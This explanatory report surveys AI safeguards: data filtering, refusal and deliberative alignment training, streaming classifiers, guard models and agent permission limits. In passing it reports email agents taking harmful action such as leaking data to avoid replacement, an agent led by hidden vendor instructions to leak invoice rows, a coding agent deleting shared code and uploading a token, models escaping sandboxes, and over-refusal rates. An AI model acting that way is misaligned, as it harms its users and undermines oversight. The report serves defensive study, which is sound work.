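A more precise filter can remove single words and phrases instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the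 computing power. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering by training a model to get worse at medical text while it learned everything else. For a model with one billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the medical knowledge as after filtering alone.

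Removing knowledge from every copy of a model also takes it away from people with good reasons to use it, such as vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to confine each sensitive topic to its own small group of weights, which a developer could delete from the public version and keep in a vetted laboratory's version. In models of up to five billion weights, one training run gave roughly the same results as five separately filtered models. Anthropic, which took part in the work, has not yet used the method in a production model, and cautions that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

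Cybersecurity is probably one of the entangled cases, since it draws on ordinary coding skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it had curbed the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from both the pretraining data and the later reinforcement learning. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the curbed model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without the curbs, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The curbed model still did better than its predecessor, so an attacker who switched to it would gain ability despite the data removal.

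Filtering may have a weaker record against offensive text because models learn attitudes differently from facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that knowledge of a laboratory technique, for example, comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no particular document to learn to be rude or to comply with a bad request. It may even need examples of toxic text to recognise what it should avoid. Some researchers have found that removing such text from pretraining can leave a model less robust to some attacks after safety training. The proposed difference between facts and attitudes is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

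Outsiders can rarely check what commercial developers filter. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model mentions removing hazardous biosecurity material, but Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Developers of protein and genome models already rely on filtering as their main safeguard. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody had previously tested how well filtering in these models resists retraining.

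### Teaching a model to refuse

Refusal training starts with a collection of requests, some harmful and some that only sound harmful. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to each request, and human labellers mark which they prefer under the developer's guidelines. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores higher. If the labellers preferred refusals when the request was for a bomb recipe and full answers when it was for help with chemistry homework, the main model should learn to respond the same way.

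Training makes a model tend to respect a guardrail but does not guarantee that it always will. Testers cannot read the boundary between allowed and disallowed requests from the model's weights, so they have to find it by trying cases.

Human labelling is slow, and labellers who reward caution can produce a model that dodges questions. *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) replaced the human labels for harmfulness with a short list of written principles. The model criticised its own draft answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the developer, Anthropic, trained it on the rewrites. A model then compared pairs of answers under the principles, and its choices replaced human ones in training the reward model. Anthropic wanted an assistant that explained its objections instead of evading the question, and it wanted to be able to change the assistant's aims without collecting new human labels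 each time.

A basic weakness remained even with written principles, because the model is not trained on the principles directly. They determine which answers earn a reward, and the model has to infer the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers from those answers and rewards alone.

### Reasoning about the policy before answering

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the rules themselves. The company used it for its o-series models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Training has four steps:

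1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives that model a set of requests along with the relevant safety policy. The model reasons about the policy and answers, and a second model that can see the policy filters out poor results.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the requests and trains the model on what remains. The model has to produce reasoning that refers to the policy without having it in view, so it learns the policy's content.
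4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the policy, as judged by a reward model that can read it.

People write the policy but do not have to write or label the answers. In one published example, a user disguises a request for help in hiding payments from the police. In its reasoning, the model works out what the request means, identifies the rule against assisting wrongdoing, and concludes that the user is trying to trick it, then declines. OpenAI reported that o1, the first model in the series, was better than GPT-4o both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous, a combination that more caution alone could not have produced.

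Attempts to apply the same idea to smaller models have had more trouble with this trade-off. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small open reasoning model on requests whose harmful aim had to be inferred from a long text. Both versions refused more of these requests than the original model did, but neither refused them reliably. The share of harmless requests refused rose from 1.6% in the original to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other. Safety training can also make a model worse at solving problems, which *ThinkSafe* (2026) calls the "safety tax". *ThinkSafe* reduces this effect by training the model on refusals written in the model's own words.

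Several newer methods try to make better use of the written policy. When a policy changes, developers normally have to turn the new rules into training examples before they can train the model on them. *PolicyAlign* (2026) addresses this delay by using a strong model to generate situations where the new policy applies. It then trains the target model to act without the policy in its context as it would with the policy there.

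In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage between pretraining and the usual safety training, in which the model reads many synthetic documents discussing its specification and the reasons behind it. They tested the method in a simulation where the model, acting as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced and can take harmful action to prevent this, such as leaking company data. One model took harmful action 68% of the time before the training and 5% after it. Another's rate fell from 54% to 7%.

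Training on policy-based reasoning without the documents, as in deliberative alignment, left the two models at 48% and 14%. This comparison included only the supervised part of OpenAI's method, without its reinforcement learning. With enough training data, training on the reasoning alone matched the new method on the second model. The extra stage may therefore do more to reduce the data that safety training needs than to raise the limit of what it can achieve.

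### Giving the safe part of an answer

A choice between complying and refusing works badly for dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show this problem in o3, an OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment. They asked it two questions about the same technical details of igniting a firework material from a distance. One sounded like an engineering problem, and the other sounded slightly more suspicious. The model answered the first in full and refused the second outright. Reasoning about the policy did not help, because the policy required the model to judge the request, and the first request looked innocent.

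OpenAI's replacement, called safe-completion training, judges the answer. The model learns to choose between answering directly, giving general guidance without operational details, and declining with a reason and some alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a helpfulness score and a safety score between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

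Suppose somebody asks how thieves break into modern cars. In an invented example, step-by-step instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A broad overview of common methods, with advice on protecting a car, might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model toward the most useful answer that the policy allows.

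With this formula, training could favour a slightly unsafe answer over a bare refusal, at least when the model doesn't find the better alternative. An answer with a minor violation might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, and its reward of 0.45 would be higher than the refusal's.

OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers to dual-use requests and did about as well as the other on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with crime, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe. One would expect roughly this result from a reward that tolerates small violations.

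Helpfulness improved most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scoring makes this gain less impressive, because a bare refusal gets the lowest score and any response with safety information or alternatives gets a higher one. A model that refused just as often but more informatively would gain a point.

Ratings from human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, are better evidence. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

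GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, also scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. Among unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement cannot be attributed to safe-completion training alone.

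A successor, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), applies a similar idea to the model's reasoning. During training, a small model received one reward for exploring risky interpretations of a request and another for ending with a safe answer. Models that learn to stop reasoning at the first sign of danger often refuse harmless requests. This model learned to keep reasoning until it found a harmless interpretation, if there was one, and achieved the best balance between safety and avoiding unnecessary refusals among open models of its type and size.

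### Are trained refusals shallow?

The best-known evidence against trained refusals comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which studied the open models Gemma and Llama 2. A language model writes one token at a time, and each depends on those before it. The researchers found that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer, which means the models had largely learned to start with a refusal. If an answer started some other way, the training had much less influence on the rest.

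This appears to be a fault of common training methods, and better ones can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly they avoided unsafe text at each position in an answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, this avoidance was 2.7 times as strong as after standard training. Models also seem to detect more harmful content than their behaviour suggests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmful content in a model's internal activity became clearer as a harmful answer went on, but the model did not act on them by itself, and the researchers had to insert special tokens to expose them.

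Deeper refusals would still leave the knowledge in the weights. Roland and colleagues describe refusals as "behavioral layers" that sit on top of what a model knows and that jailbreaks can get past. *Deep Ignorance*, an article by EleutherAI, the research group behind the filtering experiments, argues that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only where users reach the model through an interface the developer monitors.

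A model may also learn the wrong lesson from its training examples. Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical examples of those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American political positions. The examples fitted both explanations, so they could not determine which one the model would learn. Similarly, a hundred refusals to help with poisons could teach a model to avoid helping people cause harm, or only to avoid certain words.

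Refusals trained into an open-weight model remain when someone downloads it, unlike a filter on the developer's server. If the user leaves the model unchanged, it still declines to encourage self-harm. This benefits ordinary users but does little to protect against attackers who retrain the model, and even routine fine-tuning can weaken the refusals by accident.

The other reply, that the model can read context better than an outside filter, is partly true. The model that writes the answer has the whole conversation and can give the safe half of an answer, while a filter that only passes or blocks text cannot. But the model can still miss harm if training has taught it to focus on the wrong part of the context. o3 also had the whole context when it answered the firework question, and the small reasoning models still missed harmful aims that they had to infer.

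Trained refusals are worth having in a rented model, but the developer's results may not carry over to the deployer's product. Li and colleagues' email agents behaved badly in a setting quite unlike the simple conversations in their safety training. The pharmacy's assistant can place orders as well as talk, so the chain should test how it behaves when ordering, even if the developer has shown that it refuses well in chat.

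## Filters that check requests and answers

The pharmacy chain cannot retrain the model it rents, but it controls what reaches the model and what reaches the customer. A filter is software that inspects text going into or out of the model and triggers an action when the text seems to break a policy. It can catch a request that the model should have refused but didn't.

### One request from start to finish

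Suppose a customer pastes in a hospital letter and asks whether she can take the painkiller it mentions with her sleeping tablets.

1. **Input check.** Before the model receives anything, the chain's software scans the message. A pattern rule finds the patient's health number and replaces it with a placeholder. A guard model then scores the message for attempts to get controlled medicines dishonestly. The score is low, so the message goes on.
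2. **Generation.** The software adds the system prompt and the leaflets for both medicines, and the model writes an answer.
3. **Output check.** Another filter reads the answer, preferably together with the question and the leaflets, and looks for advice that contradicts them.
4. **Action.** If the answer passes, the customer sees it. Otherwise the software does whatever the chain has chosen for that kind of problem.

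The output filter can wait for the whole answer, which gives it the most information but may leave the customer looking at a blank screen for ten seconds. Most chat products instead stream the answer, showing words as the model produces them. The filter then has to score unfinished text every few tokens, and the customer may have read the beginning of an answer before the filter stops it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the company's interface ends a stopped answer with a refusal signal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text.

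The software that carries out a filter's decision needs testing too. While red teamers were attacking an early Anthropic filter, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. This made it look as though one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

A filter can block a request or answer, but it can also take less drastic action. Redaction removes only the offending part, which works for a health number but not for advice on deceiving a doctor, where the harm is spread throughout the text. A warning leaves the answer in place and adds a caution. Logging changes nothing for the customer, so it suits a new filter whose error rate the chain doesn't yet know. The chain can also send the exchange to a pharmacist for review, but this is slow and practical only if the filter flags few cases.

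### Handing over to a weaker model

A developer with several models can also have a less capable one answer flagged requests. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. When the classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's outputs to train a competitor), Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. Anthropic tells the user when this happens.

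Sending flagged requests to a weaker model is meant to give honest users a decent answer while denying attackers the stronger model's dangerous abilities. This works only if the weaker model is safe enough on the flagged topic. It also makes false positives less harmful, so a developer can use a stricter filter. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, and the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions overall.

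In Anthropic's programming interface, developers can let the category of a flagged request determine which model takes over. Some categories have no recommended replacement, so if a developer prompts the model to write out its private reasoning, for example, the refusal stands. If the filter interrupts a streamed answer, the weaker model continues from the text already on the screen.

For about an hour afterwards, the interface normally sends later turns of that conversation straight to the weaker model, to avoid paying for attempts that the filter would probably block again. One false alarm can therefore lower the quality of answers to later, unrelated questions.

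Documentation quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* said that Anthropic would originally limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about building advanced language models, for example by modifying the prompt, instead of handing the requests over. Users would not be told. After researchers complained, the company switched to a visible handover within days, Fortune (2026) reported. Hidden limits are a problem for validation because users cannot report a false positive they never noticed, and outside testers cannot tell a restricted model from one that is bad at the task.

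### What a filter can be built from

Keyword and pattern rules need the fewest resources of any filter and are the easiest to check. They work well for text with a fixed form, such as card numbers, but poorly for detecting intent. A rule that blocks the word "overdose" would block a parent who uses it to ask for help after a child has swallowed tablets, and miss an attacker who avoids it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a pair of open-weight guard models, describes the same weakness in trained filters that rely too much on vocabulary.

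Scripted dialogue rules control the course of a conversation. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from 2023, lets a developer write example messages for a topic and the steps that should follow. When a new message resembles the examples, the software follows the script. The pharmacy could script order cancellations so that the assistant always asks for the order number first. The assistant is then predictable on topics the chain has foreseen, although the software may still fail to match an unusual message to the right script.

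Guard models are trained on labelled examples, so they handle paraphrases better than keyword rules do. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) uses a language model to classify requests and answers against a list of risks, an approach that later open guard models followed.

Some newer guard models take the deployer's own policy as input with each message. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models released in October 2025. Both models reason about the policy before giving a label, which takes extra time and computing power for each message.

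Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, compared trained filters with three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that only received instructions: one with plain instructions, one that reasoned first, and one with 32 worked examples. Filters trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped more jailbreaks than any of these, refused fewer ordinary conversations and used less computing power. The comparison is nearly two years old and covers one narrow policy, chemical weapons. It is weaker evidence about an airline's fare rules, which change often and which few people attack.

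Finally, a probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. Because the model computes these anyway, a probe needs little extra computation. But it requires access to the activations, which the pharmacy doesn't have, and developers have to train a new probe for each model.

### How a score becomes a decision

Most trained filters produce a score, such as an estimated probability that the text breaks the policy. The deployer then picks a threshold, and the software acts on anything above it. Suppose the chain tests a filter on 200 attempts to get controlled medicines dishonestly and 10,000 legitimate questions, with these invented results:

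| Threshold | Attempts flagged, out of 200 | Legitimate questions flagged, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 196 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 184 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 8 |

One way to choose a threshold is to set the highest false positive rate the chain can tolerate, then find the threshold that catches the most attempts within that limit. With a limit of 0.5%, or 50 legitimate questions, the chain would choose a threshold of 0.5. Sharma and colleagues used this approach for a pair of filters, trying combinations of thresholds. They let the false positive rate rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on real multi-turn conversations and by up to 5 points on harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous.

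The chain could also use two thresholds, for example blocking everything above 0.8 and sending anything between 0.5 and 0.8 to a pharmacist. In this test, the pharmacist would review 34 attempts and 37 legitimate questions. In live use, nearly all the reviewed messages would be legitimate, because attempts are much rarer than in the test.

Developers sometimes set the threshold so that the filter blocks requests they believe are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". A wider margin reduces misses, and a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter will probably reach something harmless.

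Anthropic thinks this is what happened when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's filters in June. It reported that weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the bypass exposed nothing unique to Fable 5. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

Developers can narrow the margin without simply accepting more misses. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in more detail, and then retrained it. When the company released Fable 5.1 in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer on cybersecurity. These figures don't measure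 how many harmful requests the filters now miss.

Streaming makes the threshold harder to set. If a filter scores every token of a 500-token answer, it has 500 chances to raise a false alarm, and one is enough to stop the answer. Developers therefore often average the score over several tokens. Averaging prevents a single odd word from stopping an answer, but a few more harmful words may get through before the filter reacts.

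### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic designed their filters to stop people from using universal jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first wrote a constitution, which here means a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list included purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list included explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted list helps a classifier learn to distinguish the two instead of treating all chemistry as suspicious.

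The team then turned the constitution into training data:

1. A model without refusal training wrote requests covering every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. A second model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
2. The team varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and applying known kinds of jailbreak. This is called data augmentation, and it teaches the classifier to recognise the same content in different forms.
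3. A language model generated further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The team added a large set of ordinary, harmless requests to keep false positives down.

They trained one classifier to judge the request and another to judge the answer as the model wrote it. The answer classifier had to learn something slightly odd, which was to predict from an unfinished answer whether the whole answer would turn out to be harmful. At first, the training judged its score at each token separately. It then shifted gradually towards the highest score so far:

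training score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω rose from 0 to 1 during the first three-quarters of training. The highest score matters because the filter stops the answer as soon as any score crosses the threshold.

Red teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, but it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate was too high for a commercial product. The team expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and switched to a smaller model for the classifiers.

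The improved version, trained only on chemical weapons, stopped over 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, while the model's own refusals stopped 14%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The widely repeated 0.38 figure is imprecise because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and another sample could easily have given 12 or 27. It also applies only to the chemical weapons rules. With the broader constitution that the red team had faced, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions than on average, so a chemistry teacher would probably have been refused more often than these average rates.

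### What the second version changed

Filters that judged the request and the answer separately could miss harmful answers that look harmless unless you know the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of this gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. In red teaming, it had about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as the earlier design, but it cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to read every answer.

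The team reduced the compute needed by using a cascade, in which a small filter checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger filter. The small filter can raise many false alarms, because an alarm only leads to a second check. In the team's first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The cascade therefore used about 43% (1/3 + 0.1) of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything.

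The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but much of the reduction came from a newer model and more efficient software. Replacing the larger classifier with an updated one cut its compute use to a third before the team added a cascade.

The production system replaced the small classifier with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a typical open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 calculations per token. Even a small separate guard model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion calculations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

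As is common with streaming filters, each of the probe's training examples had one label for the whole exchange, so a harmless introduction to a harmful answer was labeled "harmful". The team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave more weight in training to the places where its harm scores were highest, so that the probe could learn to score only the later part as harmful. Removing either change let more jailbreaks through.

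When the probe flags an exchange, the larger classifier scores it too, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These scores are log-odds, so 0 means a 50% chance of harm and negative scores mean a lower chance. Suppose the probe gives +1 (about 73%) and the classifier gives −3 (about 5%). The final score is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.80, or about 31%, and with a threshold of 0 the exchange would go through. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

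| System | How it works | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | Small classifier on everything, larger one on about 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Probe on everything, classifier on about 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

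Anthropic measured the production system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. Out of 100,000 requests, the probe would pass about 5,500 to the classifier, and the system would refuse about 50. Red teamers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in this system than in the other three.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which probably overstates the improvement. Their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop from 0.38% seems to have come from something other than the new architecture, such as different thresholds or traffic. The production system also refused slightly more than the cascade without a probe, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The reduction in computation is a clearer achievement than the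 reduction in refusals.

The 0.05% refusal rate also may not hold for other Anthropic filters. The launch figure for Fable 5 was up to 5% of sessions, but it covers many more topics and a much wider safety margin, and a session can contain many requests.

A fast first check can also filter by topic. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a fast classifier that only determines whether content relates to biology, followed by a more careful check of anything that does. A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful intention, so this approach may miss less. However, the more careful check must also process harmless biology content, such as students' homework questions, which uses more computation.

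### What newer guard models add

Outsiders cannot download the classifiers that Anthropic uses to protect its own models. *HaloGuard 1.0*, from the company Astroware AI, applies the same approach to open-weight models that anyone can run. Its constitution has 46 policies (29 for harmful content and 17 for harmless content), divided into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, Astroware generated matching harmless requests that kept the topic and much of the vocabulary but changed the purpose, so a classifier that relied on words alone would fail to tell them apart.

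The training data covers 46 languages, with harmful and harmless examples in each. Including both is important because attackers often use translation to disguise their requests. If most of the Tamil text were harmful, a classifier could learn to treat Tamil itself as a warning sign.

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion weights, averaged a false positive rate of 4.3%, a false negative rate of 9.5% and an F1 score of 90.9 across seven public tests. That F1 score was higher than those of open guard models more than 30 times its size. The larger version, with 4 billion weights, scored 92.0, mostly because it had fewer false positives. Both check only requests, so the pharmacy would still need another filter to catch an answer that contradicts a leaflet.

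Mo and colleagues instead cover many kinds of harm by dividing the work among specialized models. In their system, RouteGuard, a router selects which of five small guard models should check a conversation. The five cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. If the router selects several, the system combines the categories they report. The router selects none if the conversation seems safe.

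On data similar to its training data, RouteGuard was only slightly better than the best single model at naming the categories of harm, with an F1 score of 72.2 against 71.8. On two held-out datasets, it scored about 53, while the best single model scored 46. The two were almost equal at detecting unsafe content on those datasets. Specialists therefore seem to help mainly with naming the harm, which is useful when the category determines the action. The design also makes it easier to cover a new threat, because a developer can train one new specialist and update the router without retraining the other specialists.

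*PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, extends probes to images as well as text. PGuard reads the protected model's activations after the model has combined the image and the text, so a single filter can check both. On requests containing images, PGuard's best F1 score was 74.1, compared with 47.4 for Llama Guard 4, a separate guard model. On text requests it scored 83.6, about the same as the best separate guard models.

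PGuard reduced the output speed of a model with 122 billion weights by at most 2.3%, while serving a second large model as a guard could raise the total cost to 2.7 times that of the protected model alone. Of the unsafe answers PGuard detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text.

Its weakness is over-refusal. The versions built on the 9-billion-weight model wrongly flagged 14% to 16% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 4% to 10% for the separate guard models. One version built on an older model flagged only 6%, so reading activations does not have to cause this many false alarms. A deployer should still check the false-alarm rate before choosing this method for its lower cost.

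### Delay, cost and missed cases

An input check that runs before generation adds its full running time to every request. To reduce this delay, the software can start the check and the model together and hold back the answer until the check finishes, but the developer then sometimes pays for an answer that is thrown away. Handing over a stopped request for a new attempt also takes time. In Anthropic's interface, when the filter stops a streamed request before any text appears, the user waits for both the failed attempt and the start of the new one.

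A deployer can save computing power by scoring output less often. PGuard can score every tenth token, so harmful text can continue for at most nine more tokens before the next score. The added risk is small for most harms, which develop over phrases or paragraphs. Scoring this infrequently would be a poor choice for preventing password leaks, because a model could print a full password between two checks.

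Cascades save the most money, but they limit how many harmful cases the system can catch. The expensive filter can only correct false alarms from the cheap one, because it never receives what the cheap one missed. Suppose the cheap filter flags 90% of harmful requests and the expensive filter confirms 95% of those. The cascade then catches 85.5%, and even a perfect expensive filter could raise this only to 90%. RouteGuard has a similar limit whenever its router fails to call a specialist that is needed.

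The Alibaba team added a separate reasoning model to check what PGuard flagged. On a set of ordinary instructions, PGuard flagged 0.215% of the answers, and the second check reduced the share blocked to 0.056%. On jailbreak prompts, the combined score rose from 95.2 to 96.7, entirely because of fewer false alarms.

A deployer that uses a cascade should therefore set the first filter's threshold low and accept the extra compute of running the second filter more often. The deployer can estimate what the first filter still misses by running the second filter on a random sample of the traffic that the first one let through.

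## Limits on what an AI agent can do

An agent can do harm without writing anything that a text filter would flag. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a company's supplier invoices. The user tells it to send the external auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note with instructions hidden in it and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is on the list of recipients, and the file name looks ordinary. A check on that step alone finds nothing wrong, because the problem is where the file's contents came from.

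Harm can also occur without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was trying to help but took more initiative than the user wanted. In one, it misread an instruction and deleted versions of code from a shared server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

When an AI agent acts, the model outputs a request, such as "send this file to this address", and ordinary software carries it out. Developers can program that software to block certain requests, and these limits don't depend on recognising harmful text.

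### Software rules and model judgement

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Software called a reference monitor sits between the agent and everything it can affect, and permits or rejects each action according to a policy. Training the model to resist manipulation still helps, but security should not depend on it.

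Software applies a rule such as "no payment above $500 without approval" the same way every time, whatever an email says, so the pharmacy chain could reasonably demand zero unconfirmed orders. But engineers can write such rules only about things they can state exactly, such as amounts, recipients and file locations. Whether "clean up my old files" covers a shared folder depends on what the user meant. A model can often work this out, but it will sometimes be wrong, and a persuasive document may change its answer. It seems best to use software rules to prevent the worst outcomes and leave a model or a person to judge what the rules can't express.

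Writing a permissions policy for an agent is harder than writing one for an ordinary program. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs. An agent's job changes with every request, so its permissions should change too. This requires translating each request into enforceable rules, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats doing so reliably as an unsolved research problem.

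### What each limit guarantees

| Limit | Guarantee, if it works | Cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (only the access the task needs) | The agent cannot use data or powers that its account lacks | Someone has to work out what each task needs, and tasks fail if they guess too low | Use the agent's own account to try things it should not be able to do |
| Allow-list of tools | Tools off the list never run | New kinds of task stall until someone adds a tool | Call tools that are off the list, and review everything the listed ones can do |
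| Argument checks | A call with a forbidden recipient, amount or file never runs | Engineers write and maintain rules for each tool | Send allowed, forbidden and malformed values straight to the checking software |
| Spending and rate limits | Losses over a period stay below a known sum | Legitimate work stops on busy days | Send requests just below and above the limit, including many at once |
| Isolated environment | Damage stays inside it | Setup and upkeep, and trouble with tasks that need outside access | Have people or models try to reach files and networks outside |
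| Human approval | The action waits for a person, who may still decide badly | Time and attention | Mix harmful requests among ordinary ones and count the approvals |
| Stop mechanism | The agent takes no new actions after a known delay | Half-finished work | Hold timed drills, some with other systems switched off |

An allow-list can leave a system exposed if it includes an unsafe tool. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes this among eleven real attacks and reports that the exemption could expose secrets from a developer's machine.

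Argument checks can close gaps of this kind by examining the instructions an agent sends to a tool. When Anthropic's Claude Code runs on the web, a separate program called a proxy relays its requests to GitHub, a service that stores code. The proxy confirms, for example, that the agent is changing only its assigned version of the code, then attaches the real access token so the agent doesn't need to hold it.

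Spending limits work without any information about the agent's purpose. If an agent can spend at most $50 per order and place at most 20 orders a day, it cannot lose more than $1,000 a day, whatever the model does. The limit has to cover all copies of the agent together, because ten copies with separate limits could lose $10,000 a day.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses an agent can reach. Anthropic advises restricting both, because an agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and an agent with open file access could alter the system to gain network access. The company describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability.

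For the strongest models, the guarantee in the table is only as reliable as the latest test of the barriers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set its strongest models to attack the barriers around its training environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers), found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI strengthened the barriers before it resumed training but, as EconoTimes notes, did not claim they were impossible to breach.

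### Human approval and approval fatigue

Most teams can't have a person approve every action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software first blocks anything on a deny list, then approves anything on an allow list, and sends the rest to a person. Developers sort actions into these groups by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

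*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agent can edit files inside the user's project without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a change could alter the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

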